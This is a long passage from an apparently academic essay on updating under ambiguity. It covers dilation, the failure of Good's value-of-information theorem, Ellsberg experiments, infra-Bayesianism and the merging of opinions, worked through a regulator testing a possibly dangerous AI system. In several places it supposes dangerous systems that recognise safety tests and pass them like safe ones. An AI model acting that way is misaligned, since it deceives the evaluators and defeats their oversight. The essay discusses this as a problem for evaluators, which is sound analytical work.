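Other studies have examined evidence of uncertain reliability without testing for dilation. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) examines behaviour that reveals a person's attitude to uncertainty about what a signal means. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, an earlier version used signals that were always informative, but people didn't know how informative, and this ambiguity made them depart further from Bayes' rule. Yucheng Liang compared uncertain signals with simple ones of the same average accuracy and found that people reacted too little to the uncertain ones, especially when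 the news was good.

In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) studied how people react to messages of ambiguous reliability. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva's account of an earlier version, people's reactions were related to their attitudes to ambiguity. But people reacted similarly when the reliability was set by a two-stage lottery with known chances, so some of what looks like a response to ambiguity may be a response to complexity.

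If Liang's result carried over to safety tests, people who doubted a test's reliability would underreact to both passes and failures, and they would underreact more to passes.

### From behaviour to rules

A person's valuation can stay the same whether or not her beliefs dilate. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that ambiguity-averse students may see that this kind of message can only make the bet less attractive, and decide not to process it. Or they may form a plan before the message and keep to it. Someone who plans to bet on red whatever the message says has exactly an even chance of winning, while someone who plans to follow the message wins only if it is true. An ambiguity-averse planner would choose the first plan and have no reason to change her valuation later. A third possibility is that some students dislike ambiguity about the urn but still treat the message as equally likely to be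 true or false, although Shishkin and Ortoleva have to assume that people have the same attitude to both kinds of ambiguity. Each explanation fits a median change of zero. Students who don't process the message, or who treat it as equally likely to be true or false, still give each colour a probability of 1/2, so their beliefs don't dilate. A student who keeps to a plan may have beliefs that dilate without affecting her valuation.

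An updating rule isn't reasonable just because people commonly follow it. Many of Wada and Kato's students expected the colours to even out, and nobody would recommend updating that way. Even if every student in Princeton had lowered their valuation after the message, White could still have said they were all mistaken.

But defenders of the worst-case rule can't dismiss the evidence entirely. Much of the rule's appeal comes from Ellsberg's urn, where thoughtful people choose as the rule recommends and often see nothing wrong with their choice. If people who dislike ambiguity also see nothing wrong with ignoring a message of unknown reliability, that should count as some evidence against combining the worst-case rule with either of the two main updating rules, and it might support planning ahead. Shishkin and Ortoleva measured only people's first responses. To learn whether people would stand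 by those responses, researchers would need to explain the arguments to them and let them revise their answers.

The experiment also has a symmetry that most real evidence lacks. It is natural to ignore a message when nothing suggests whether it is true or false. The regulator's test isn't symmetric in this way, because a failure would be evidence of safety only if dangerous systems passed more than 90% of the time. If she ignored a pass, her upper probability of danger would stay at 10% instead of rising to 10.5%, and she would withhold the system at either value. Ignoring a failure would matter more, because her upper probability would stay at 10% instead of rising to 50%, and she might then accept later evidence of safety that was far too weak.

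## Refusing free evidence and departing from plans

White's coin left open whether the woman should have paid not to look at it. Someone with a single prior should not pay. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson came close to it in a 1931 article.

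### Good's theorem and the step that fails

Suppose someone with prior *p* has to choose an option and can first see the result of an experiment at no cost. Let *V<sub>p</sub>*(*f* | *E*) be the expected utility of option *f* once she knows the result *E*. Then

$$\max_f \sum_E p(E)\,V_p(f \mid E) \;\le\; \sum_E p(E)\,\max_f V_p(f \mid E)$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of looking first. Whatever the result, she can still take the option she would have chosen without it, so looking does not lower her expected value. It raises her expected value if at least one result would make her choose differently. The theorem assumes that looking does not change the outcomes, and that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option.

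The left side also relies on a fact about single priors, that the value of an option today is the average of its values after the possible results. With a set of priors and the worst-case rule, this becomes an inequality:

$$V(f) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in C} \sum_E p(E)\,V(f \mid E)$$

Before the experiment, a single prior has to be the worst for the option as a whole, but afterwards each result can have its own worst prior. An option can therefore look good beforehand and bad after every result, and then Good's argument no longer holds.

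### A test the regulator would pay not to see

Suppose the regulator knows that the probability of danger is exactly 0.8%. Releasing the system is worth 1 − 100 × 0.008 = 0.2, so without further evidence she releases it. Someone now offers her a free test. Safe systems pass it half the time, and dangerous ones pass with a probability *q* that could be anything from 0 to 1. After a pass, the probability of danger is

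$$\frac{0.008\,q}{0.008\,q + 0.992 \times 0.5}$$

which runs from 0, if dangerous systems never pass, to 1.59%, if they always do. After a failure, 1 − *q* replaces *q* and the range is the same. Either result dilates the original 0.8%. The worst-case value of release falls to −0.59, so she holds the system and gets 0. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 0.2 not to see the result, which is a fifth of what a safe release is worth.

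Maximum-likelihood updating would not help her. A pass is most probable if dangerous systems always pass, and a failure is most probable if they always fail, so the rule puts the probability of danger at 1.59% after either result, and she would still hold the system.

It helps to compare the plans she could make before the test.

| Plan | Dangerous systems always pass | They pass half the time | They never pass | Lowest value |
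|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release whatever the result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Release only after a pass | −0.296 | 0.1 | 0.496 | −0.296 |
| Release only after a failure | 0.496 | 0.1 | −0.296 | −0.296 |
| Hold whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plan to release after either result is a hedge. If dangerous systems always pass, release is riskier after a pass and perfectly safe after a failure, and if they never pass, the reverse is true. Once she has seen the result, full-Bayesian updating makes her consider only the risk of release after that result, no longer offset by the safety of release after the other.

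The refusal is odd because, under every prior in her set, looking at the test result is at least as good as not looking. If she knew *q*, Good's theorem would apply, and deciding after the test would be worth at least the 0.2 she gets by deciding without it. With *q* at 10%, for example, she would release only after a pass, and her expected value would rise from 0.2 to 0.42. She accepts a loss to avoid the test only because she doesn't know *q*.

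But if the only options are to release or withhold the system, a regulator who would withhold it without a test does not face this problem. Withholding is worth 0 whatever happens, and full-Bayesian updating lets her release after a result only if release is worth at least 0 under every prior, so testing cannot leave her with less than 0 under any of them. The regulator of the earlier sections, whose range reached 10%, would withhold without a test, so she never has a reason to refuse a free one, even if it dilates her range.

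### The urn again

A closely related problem arises with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose the player learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and may then change her bet. The table gives her choice from each of Ellsberg's pairs of bets, with the worst-case chances of winning in brackets.

| Pair of bets | Before the news | After "not yellow", full-Bayesian | After "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
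|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or black | Red (1/3 against 0) | Red (1/3 against 0) | Black (2/3 against 1/3) |
| "Red or yellow", or "black or yellow" | "Black or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3) | "Red or yellow" (1/3 against 0) | "Black or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3) |

Full-Bayesian updating keeps her first choice and reverses the second, and maximum-likelihood updating does the opposite.

No other rule of the same kind would do better, because once yellow is ruled out, both pairs become the same choice between red and black. The player wanted red in one pair and black in the other, so if she considers only what can still happen, she has to break one of her plans.

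A person can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism while having unrestricted ambiguity aversion. Dynamic consistency requires that, if two options pay the same outside *E*, she ranks them after *E* as she did before. Consequentialism requires that, once *E* has happened, payoffs outside *E* make no difference to her. Together they imply that changing a payoff that two options share outside *E* can never change her ranking of them, even beforehand. Ellsberg's players do change their rankings, although his two pairs of options differ only in what yellow pays. The economist Paolo Ghirardato showed in 2002 that anyone who satisfies both principles for every possible event maximises expected utility with a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

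### Which principle people give up

Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, tested this with real money. A working paper with the same title, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), gives the details. The urn held 10 balls of one colour and 20 of two other colours in unknown proportions, and a correct bet paid 4 euros. Participants chose between the bets in each of Ellsberg's two pairs, then chose again supposing that one of the two ambiguous colours had been ruled out. Ninety people took part, and the researchers dropped six who reported no preference on at least one question.

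| Choices consistent with | Ambiguity-averse | Neutral | Ambiguity-seeking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles | – | 21 | – | 21 |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | – | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |

A dash marks a combination that the design makes impossible. Overall, 77% of participants satisfied consequentialism and 32% satisfied dynamic consistency. The published figures are 73% and 32.2%.

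The raw comparison favours consequentialism, because random answers would satisfy it half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But among the 52 people who were not neutral, 79% were consequentialist and only 12% were dynamically consistent, a lower share than random choice would produce. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse people who satisfied consequentialism, 83% chose as full-Bayesian updating predicts and 17% as maximum likelihood predicts. This supports full-Bayesian updating more strongly than the earlier experiment by Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler, in which the students bet for imaginary francs.

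The participants only imagined hearing the news. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 people a real signal, which was whether a numbered card was odd or even. The odd cards had the same mixture of colours as the even ones. Before the signal, someone could hedge by betting on blue if the card was odd and on yellow if it was even, which had a known chance of winning of 67 in 200. The signal destroyed the hedge, much as the test result does for the regulator. Of the ambiguity-averse people who had hedged, 77% then switched to red, the colour with a known chance, and 18% kept to their plan.

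Of the 51 ambiguity-averse people, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The first figure is probably too low, because many of these people never had a hedging plan to abandon. They had bet on red from the start, even though the hedge had a slightly better chance of winning.

The participants did not know that they would choose a second time, so the experiment can't show whether they would have anticipated switching, or what they would have paid to prevent it. Shishkin and Ortoleva found that 37% of ambiguity-averse students would give up some winnings to avoid an ambiguous message, which suggests that some people do anticipate switching.

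### The charge of irrationality

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think the conflict discredits ambiguity aversion itself. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), they argued that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational has to accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or responding to irrelevant sunk costs.

The urn illustrates the sunk-cost problem. Suppose two players have both heard "not yellow" and may now bet on red or black. Only one of them would have won if the ball had been yellow. If each keeps to her original plan, they bet on different colours because of a prize that neither can win any more. If they ignore that prize and bet alike, at least one of them abandons her plan, and if she had expected to do so, she might have paid not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to treat Ellsberg's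 choices as a mistake. In ordinary life, people are right to be wary of bets whose odds someone else may have rigged, but they carry this habit over to an experiment where it isn't warranted.

The problems they describe are real, but a single prior has problems too. It would make the regulator consistent without making her choice any safer. If she decided that dangerous systems pass half the time, she would release the system whatever the test showed, which is the plan with the best guarantee. If she decided that they pass 10% of the time, she would release it only after a pass. That plan is worth −0.296 if dangerous systems always pass, and she has no evidence that they don't.

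### Fitting the set to the test

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Epstein and Schneider keep both principles by requiring the set of priors to be *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the test results with a second member's posterior after a pass and a third member's posterior after a failure. The worst case for the whole problem is then made up of the worst cases on each branch, and the inequality that blocked Good's argument becomes an equality. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite an earlier result by Sarin and Wakker that the worst-case rule is the only model of ambiguity that can satisfy both principles in this way.

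The regulator's set is not rectangular. One prior gives danger a probability of 1.59% after a pass, and another gives it 1.59% after a failure, but no prior does both. To make the set rectangular, she would have to add a prior that does, and that prior would also give danger a probability of 1.59% before the test. Her initial range would then be 0 to 1.59%, so she would hold the system from the beginning. The test could no longer do harm by preventing its release.

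She becomes consistent by giving up her knowledge that the probability of danger is 0.8%. The same thing happens with the urn. If the player expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set that contains Ellsberg's priors puts the chance of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. She would then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so Ellsberg's pattern disappears.

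Whether a set of priors is rectangular also depends on which evidence the decision maker expects and in what order. A regulator who switched to another test might need a different set, even though she had learned nothing about the system. That is reasonable if the set describes her preferences, but hard to accept if it is meant to describe her evidence.

### Planning around one's later choices

In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2011), Siniscalchi leaves the set of priors unchanged and gives up dynamic consistency. He describes a person who works backwards. She predicts what she will choose after each piece of evidence, rules out the plans she would not carry out, and chooses the best of the rest.

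For the regulator, this means refusing the test. She predicts that she will hold the system after either result, so taking the test is worth 0 and refusing it is worth 0.2. A less foresighted regulator would accept the test, plan to release the system regardless of the result, and then hold it instead. Foresight preserves the 0.2, but it also makes her averse to evidence.

On this account, she would lose nothing by seeing the result if she could bind herself beforehand, and a binding commitment would be worth as much to her as not looking. A regulator might bind herself by publishing her release criteria in advance. But she would have to commit publicly to releasing a system that fails its test, and few officials would want to defend that afterwards.

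### Ignoring the result

In *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue that a person with a set of priors can be better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what she wants to predict, and that ignoring it also prevents dilation.

The regulator's table supports them. Of the four plans, releasing regardless of the test result has the highest guarantee, and adding a coin toss would not improve on it. This advice differs from refusing the test, because she can look at the result as long as it doesn't change her decision.

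Whether she should ignore a test depends on how much she knows about it. If dangerous systems pass at most 30% of the time, releasing only after a pass has a guaranteed value of 0.258, and ignoring the result would waste a useful test. The two plans have the same guaranteed value when that limit is about 37%. She has to choose between them before she sees the result and then keep to her choice, because after a failure the highest probability of danger in her set is 1.59%, and applying the worst-case rule at that point would lead her to hold.

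### Updating in the light of the plan

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. In *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007), they apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen so that the plan that was best beforehand is still best afterwards. The choice of priors depends on the evidence, the original plan and the other options she had.

For example, after a pass the regulator could keep only the priors on which dangerous systems pass at most 63% of the time. The probability of danger is then at most 1%, so she can release the system as planned. After a failure, she would keep only the priors on which dangerous systems pass at least 37% of the time. Selecting priors in the same way preserves both Ellsberg choices after the news "not yellow".

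The method works, but it makes her beliefs depend on her plan. A pass is no evidence that dangerous systems often fail the test. She drops the priors on which they rarely fail because those priors conflict with the plan, so the priors she keeps are hard to interpret as a judgement about the test. Two regulators with the same original set, test result and current options may also disagree about whether to release the system, because they had planned differently for a failure that did not happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this sensitivity to sunk costs. The economist Mark Machina had already argued in 1989 that it need not be a fault, since a risk that someone has borne can still matter to her after it fails to materialise.

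*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2020 as part of their AI alignment research, reaches a similar result with a better way of tracking the quantities involved. They designed it for an agent learning about a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe completely, so each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent follows the worst-case rule.

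When evidence arrives, the agent keeps two things for each prior. The first is the probability that the prior gave to each state that is still possible, without scaling these up to add to one. The second is a constant, the expected payoff that its plan would have earned on the branches that are now closed. If *g* is what the plan yields outside *E*, the agent ranks each option *f* by

$$\min_{p \in C} \left[ \sum_{s \in E} p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \sum_{s \notin E} p(s)\,u(g(s)) \right]$$

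The full theory then rescales the result without changing the ranking. Setting *g* to the best possible outcome gives the pessimistic comparison from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximum-likelihood updating. Kosoy and Appel instead set *g* to what the agent would actually have received.

Suppose the regulator planned to release the system whatever the result, and it passes. Releasing it on this branch contributes 0.496 − 0.792*q*, and the constant from the failure branch is −0.296 + 0.792*q*, so the total is 0.2 for every *q*. Holding the system contributes 0 and leaves only the constant, which could be as low as −0.296, so she releases it. She has discarded no prior, and the constant keeps the failure-branch payoff in her calculation, where it offsets the effect of *q* on the payoff from releasing after a pass.

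However, the update makes her stick to bad plans as well as good ones. If she had planned to hold the system after a failure, the constant would be 0 and releasing the system after a pass would be worth −0.296 at worst, so she would hold it then too. "Hold whatever the result" is therefore also stable, though it is worth 0 instead of 0.2. She still has to compare whole plans at the start. One test gives only four plans, but the number doubles with every further possible result.

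### When refusing evidence is defensible

According to Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld accepts dilation but recommends rejecting the worst-case rule, because it makes people devalue free information when dilation occurs. He has defended an alternative from the philosopher Isaac Levi, which permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior. In Pedersen and Wheeler's view, whether Good's conclusion binds someone facing dilation depends on that person's set of priors and decision rule, and so on what they believe and value.

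Bradley and Steele take a position between these in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). They show that Good's theorem does not carry over to sets of priors under the decision rules they find plausible, and they prefer rules that permit a person to refuse free evidence over rules that require her to refuse it. The worst-case rule requires the regulator to refuse the test if she expects to hold the system after it. Under Levi's rule, she may release or hold the system after either result, so she may take the test, or decline it because she suspects that she would end up holding the system.

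That permission is easiest to defend when she has a good plan, expects to abandon it and has no way to bind herself. But with the original range of 0.1% to 10%, Levi's rule also allows her to release the system untested, because release has the higher expected utility under the 0.1% prior. A regulator who adopted Levi's rule to avoid paying to remain ignorant would therefore also give up the rule that had required her to be cautious.

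## When repeated evidence narrows the range

So far, the regulator has seen one or two test results at a time. When she did not know how often dangerous systems pass, a single test could widen her range whether the system passed or failed. Several theorems give reason to expect that hundreds of tests would narrow her range anyway, but they depend on conditions that safety testing can easily fail to meet.

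### Merging opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result in 1962. It concerns two people who start with different priors and update by Bayes' rule on the same growing stream of evidence. Their disagreement is measured by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, the same measure used for distention. Under the theorem's conditions, this gap shrinks to zero, and both people are certain beforehand that it will.

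Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the result to sets of priors in 1990. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out both theorems. In plain words, the conditions are these:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| All the priors are updated by Bayes' rule on the same evidence | Different evidence can keep them apart |
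| No prior rules out anything that another considers possible | The disagreement can be total and permanent |
| The evidence eventually settles every question at issue | The priors agree about the observations and still disagree about the rest |
| Every prior in the set is a mixture of a finite list of priors | Any two priors merge, but at every stage some pair may still be far apart |

The second condition explains why a prior that treated 10% as the fixed frequency of dangerous systems did not change after a hundred safe ones. That prior gives probability zero to every other long-run frequency, including the 0.1% that the other prior treats as fixed. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows that the largest difference between the probabilities two such priors assign to the same event is 100 percentage points at every stage, because there is always some event that has probability one under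 one prior and zero under the other. A prior that gave even a little probability to lower frequencies would have shifted toward them after the hundred safe systems.

The last condition matters only for sets of priors. If every prior in the set is a mixture of, say, five extreme ones, the largest disagreement is always between two of those five. There are only ten such pairs, so the whole set has merged once the slowest pair has. With infinitely many extreme priors, there may be no slowest pair. Schervish and Seidenfeld found weaker forms of merging that hold under weaker assumptions, but the whole set may then not merge at a common pace.

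The regulator meets all four conditions if she knows her test's pass rates and can repeat it independently. Her set consists of mixtures of the 0.1% prior and the 10% prior. A long enough record shows whether the system passes at the rate of a safe one or a dangerous one. The highest odds in her set remain 111 times the lowest, but the gap between her highest and lowest probabilities shrinks toward zero.

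Stewart and Nielsen prove a similar theorem for cases where the test results are uncertain and people only become more or less confident that something happened. The theorem needs extra assumptions, including that people expect their future probabilities to equal their present ones on average.

None of this guarantees that predictions will converge quickly. In QuantEcon's example, one person expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and another expects 89%. After 600 tosses, 64% of them heads, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But they still differ by 23 points on the probability of some event involving the whole future sequence. This larger gap shrinks roughly inversely with the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take about 340,000 tosses.

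Evidence can also drive priors apart before bringing them together. Stewart and Nielsen point out that short-run dilation is consistent with long-run merging. For example, the coin toss dilated the probability of a "match" with the election result, but counting the votes removes that ambiguity. The theorem is therefore no use to a regulator who has to decide before the ambiguity is resolved.

### A set that learns

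Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, shows how a person can start with almost no opinion and still learn. Suppose each trial of a system ends in failure or success, and the chance of failure is the same every time. Each prior in the set behaves as if its holder had already seen *s* imaginary trials, of which a fraction *t* were failures. The number *s* is the same for every prior, while *t* can be anything between 0 and 1. After *n* real trials with *k* failures, such a prior gives the next trial a probability of failure of

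$$\frac{k + st}{n + s}$$

so the range runs from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). Before any trials it is 0 to 1. With *s* = 2 and no failures, the upper probability is

$$\frac{2}{n+2}$$

which is what someone would estimate if both imaginary trials had been failures. It falls below 1% after 199 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 10,000 after 19,999. Each failure along the way is expensive. With one failure on the record, the regulator would need 299 trials to get below 1%.

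The analyst chooses the value of *s*. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and with *s* = 1 the required numbers fall to 100 and 10,000. That factor of two is modest given how few assumptions the method starts with. The greater difficulty is that the trials must test the outcome that matters. If "failure" means a catastrophe after release, nobody can run 19,999 such trials.

### Belief inertia

The model learns because *s* has a limit. Without one, the set would contain priors that need arbitrarily large amounts of evidence to change much. For example, a prior with 20,000 imaginary trials, 90% of them failures, still gives the next trial an 89% chance of failure after 199 successes. Every prior in this larger set would eventually learn, and any two would merge. But after any number of trials, some priors would have barely changed, so the range would stay at 0 to 1. This is belief inertia, an example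 of the fourth condition failing.

Walley knew of the problem and limited *s* to avoid it. Alberto Piatti and colleagues showed in 2009 that the limit is not enough if the observations are imperfect. Suppose the regulator's monitoring misses one failure in a hundred. The set contains priors under which the system almost certainly fails every time. One observed success would rule that out if the monitoring were perfect, but here it might be a missed failure, and so might the next 198. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, but for any record, some prior in the set gives constant failure a high enough initial probability that it remains the more likely explanation. The upper probability of failure therefore stays at 100%, and would even if the monitoring missed only one failure in a million.

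One remedy is to exclude the extreme priors, for instance by requiring *t* to lie between 5% and 95%. This restores learning but needs a justification, because people adopted the wide set to avoid excluding anything without evidence. The philosopher Aron Vallinder argues that inertia affects far more beliefs than people had noticed, and that it is hard to escape without giving up the idea that the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Another remedy is a threshold rule, which discards priors that predicted badly.

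A third option is to do without priors. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, starts from complete ignorance, which he says rules out ordinary Bayesian inference. He constructs measures of support whose error rate over repeated use has a known limit. Confidence limits have the same kind of guarantee. For example, 299 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This approach avoids inertia, but its guarantee concerns how often the method misleads people and doesn't supply the probability that the worst-case rule needs.

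### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more practical approach called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor can seldom defend a complete prior for a program's failure rate, but she may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 99% confident that the program fails at most once in 100,000 uses". The method finds which of the priors that fit this statement gives the most pessimistic answer after updating on the evidence.

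Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues published the basic calculation in 2011. If an assessor has a doubt *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, the highest probability of failure on the next use is

$$x + y - xy$$

The worst prior puts all the doubt on a program that always fails, and the remaining probability on a failure rate of *y*. If the doubt is 1% and *y* is 1 in 100,000, the probability of failure is just over 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, so improving the claimed rate to 1 in a million would barely reduce it.

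Trials without a failure quickly change this, because a single success rules out "always fails". Under the worst prior, the doubt then falls on a program that fails often enough to matter but could plausibly have passed every trial. After *n* successes, such a program fails roughly once in *n* uses. The same method gives an upper probability of about 1 in 21,000 after a hundred successes and about 1 in 73,000 after a thousand.

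To get below 1 in 10,000, this assessor needs 41 successes, compared with 19,999 in the imprecise Dirichlet model. The difference comes entirely from her initial 99% confidence. That confidence may be reasonable if she based it on a proof of the program's correctness or a long record of similar programs, but if it was a guess, the 41 successes did very little to support it. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the failure rate that her stated confidence allows, but it takes that confidence as given.

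### Evidence of unknown reliability

Suppose that safe systems pass the regulator's test 90% of the time, as before, that the tests are independent, and that she can put a ceiling on how often dangerous systems pass. To bring the 10% prior below the 1% threshold, the evidence has to favour safety by a factor of more than 11. In the worst case, dangerous systems pass at the ceiling rate, and each pass contributes a factor of 90% divided by the ceiling.

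| Dangerous systems pass at most | Passes in a row needed | Chance that a safe system manages this | Tests needed if it passes 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 81% | about 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 59% | about 7 |
| 80% | 21 | 11% | about 65 |
| 89% | 215 | 1 in 7 billion | about 4,570 |
| 90% | no number is enough | – | no number is enough |

The second column makes testing look easier than it is, because a safe system fails one test in ten and will rarely pass many in a row. The last column allows for these failures, which count as evidence of danger. At a ceiling of 89%, a typical safe system would need thousands of tests. If research on the test could lower the ceiling to 80%, it would need about 65. Tightening the bound on the test's reliability can therefore help far more than repeating the test.

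With a ceiling of 95%, as in the test that caused dilation, 41 passes in a row would raise the upper probability of danger above 50%, because a dangerous system that recognises the test is more likely than a safe one to produce such a run. A more typical record, with 90% passes, would leave a range from almost 0 to 10%, however many passes and failures it contained.

A person with a single prior can run into the same trouble. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, a draft of an article published in 2016, study two people who see the same endless sequence of signals and are unsure how the signals relate to the truth. Both learn the long-run frequency of each signal. They still have to judge how likely that frequency was under each hypothesis. In the regulator's terms, if the system passes a fraction *ρ* of its tests in the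 long run, the odds of danger settle at

$$\frac{p(D)}{p(\text{safe})} \times \frac{f_D(\rho)}{f_S(\rho)}$$

where *f<sub>D</sub>* and *f<sub>S</sub>* are her probability densities for the pass rates of dangerous and safe systems. An infinite number of tests thus amounts to one piece of evidence of limited strength.

For example, suppose she thinks a safe system's pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 80% to 100%, and a dangerous system's anything from 0 to 100%. The system passes 90% of an enormous number of tests. That pass rate has five times the probability density if the system is safe, so her probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.2% and stays there. A colleague also starts at 10%, but he suspects that many dangerous systems recognise tests. He thinks a dangerous system has a 50% chance of a pass rate above 80%, spread evenly over that range, so his probability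 settles at 5.3%. They now agree about how often the system will pass in future, but further results will never bring them to agree about whether it is dangerous. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which here implies agreement only about future test results.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a very small amount of doubt about the signals can be enough to keep two people from agreeing. Each may be nearly certain of learning the truth and also nearly certain that they will end up disagreeing. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, when the frequency is close to what the first person expected, she learns from it, but she knows that the second expected something else and so may decide that the signals are uninformative and go back to his prior. Under some further technical assumptions, a small amount of doubt leaves only a small disagreement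 if both people's densities for the signal's reliability are concentrated around the same value. If they are concentrated around different values, the outcome depends on the tails of the densities. When the densities fall off very fast, as a normal distribution does, a surprising frequency still persuades people, and they end up close to agreement. A substantial disagreement remains when the tails are thick, because a surprising frequency then doesn't persuade them.

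Sets of priors make the problem worse under full-Bayesian updating. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study a person who estimates a quantity from many sources of ambiguous precision. As the number of sources grows without limit, each of her priors concentrates on a single value, but these values fill an interval, and her cautious estimate is almost always wrong.

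Suppose thousands of laboratories measure the same quantity. Their errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, but an analyst knows only that each laboratory's variance is between 1/2 and 2. Her set contains a prior for every way of assigning variances to laboratories. One of these happens to assign a variance of 1/2 to the laboratories with high readings and 2 to the rest. It therefore gives the high readings four times the weight of the others, and its estimate settles about 0.55 standard deviations above the truth. Another prior's estimate settles equally far below. More laboratories don't narrow the range between these estimates, because each new one could also be precise or imprecise.

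Yet *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) points out that the plain average of the readings converges on the truth whatever the variances are. In this case the lasting ambiguity comes from the updating rule, and a better method would remove it. But averaging works here because the errors are centred on the truth. If the sources may also be biased, averaging can still leave a range of possible values. A dangerous system that behaves well during tests creates this kind of bias.

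A different decision rule can also restore learning. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, consider a source whose signals may be anything from worthless to perfect but never point the wrong way. A person who applied the worst-case rule when choosing how to interpret the signals would assume they were worthless and ignore them. Che, Li and Luo propose that she instead minimise regret, the gap between her belief and the belief of someone who knew the source's quality. If she started from even odds, one signal would move her to 75%, halfway between ignoring the signal (50%) and trusting it fully (100%).

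If the source is in fact fixed and even slightly informative, she eventually learns the truth, but slowly. Her error shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of signals, while an informed person's error shrinks exponentially in the number itself. Ignoring constants, she needs about 10,000 signals where the informed person needs 100. This changes what caution means for a regulator, because ignoring good evidence adds to regret, just as trusting bad evidence does.

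### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

At a ceiling of 90%, the regulator can't rule out that a dangerous system passes exactly as often as a safe one, in which case it couldn't distinguish the two from any test record, however long. Statisticians call such hypotheses non-identifiable.

Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, prove that ambiguity fades if the evidence comes to support a set of models that make identical predictions, even if nobody learns which of them is true. That is enough for someone betting on the next test result, but the regulator cares about what happens after release, where the same two hypotheses make very different predictions.

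Epstein and Halevy describe a similar difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A high death rate among confirmed cases could have meant that the virus was very dangerous, or that doctors were testing only people who were already severely ill. Further cases gathered in the same way fitted both explanations equally well. Testing a random sample of people would have distinguished the two explanations. The regulator likewise needs an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and another thousand runs of her test will not provide one.

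### Tests that share a flaw

The table also assumed that a dangerous system's chance of passing is independent from one test to the next. Suppose instead that dangerous systems are of two kinds. A fraction *r* of them recognise this type of test and pass it 90% of the time, as safe systems do. The others pass 10% of the time. After *n* passes in a row, the likelihood ratio is

$$r + (1-r)\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{n}$$

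which can never fall below *r*. If *r* is 20%, the 10% prior falls to 3.1% after one pass and 2.3% after two. After a hundred it is 2.2%, and the regulator still holds the system. The first two tests have done nearly all that this type of test can do.

A second type of test with its own flaw would help much more. If 20% of dangerous systems recognise each type, and recognising one makes a system no more likely to recognise the other, two passes on each type bring the 10% prior down to 0.49%, and she releases the system after four tests. This independence is a strong assumption, because a system capable enough to recognise one type of test may well recognise both, and in the worst case the second type adds nothing. She would have to show that the flaws have different causes before multiplying the two likelihood ratios.

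### A system that changes while it is studied

Every result so far assumes that the thing under study stays the same. Epstein and Schneider illustrate why this matters with urns of five balls. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white. Of the other four, at least one is black and at least one is white, and nothing is known about the remaining two. If someone keeps drawing from the same urn and replacing the ball, the ambiguity should disappear in the long run, because the proportion of black draws will show how many of its balls are black.

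Now suppose that a new administrator replaces the four other balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. Only the colour of the coin-toss ball stays fixed. Even a player who knew that this ball was black could say only that the chance of drawing black next is between 2/5 and 4/5, because the player can learn little from past draws about what the next administrator will choose. In Epstein and Schneider's model, once people in this position have learned what is constant, further evidence doesn't narrow their range.

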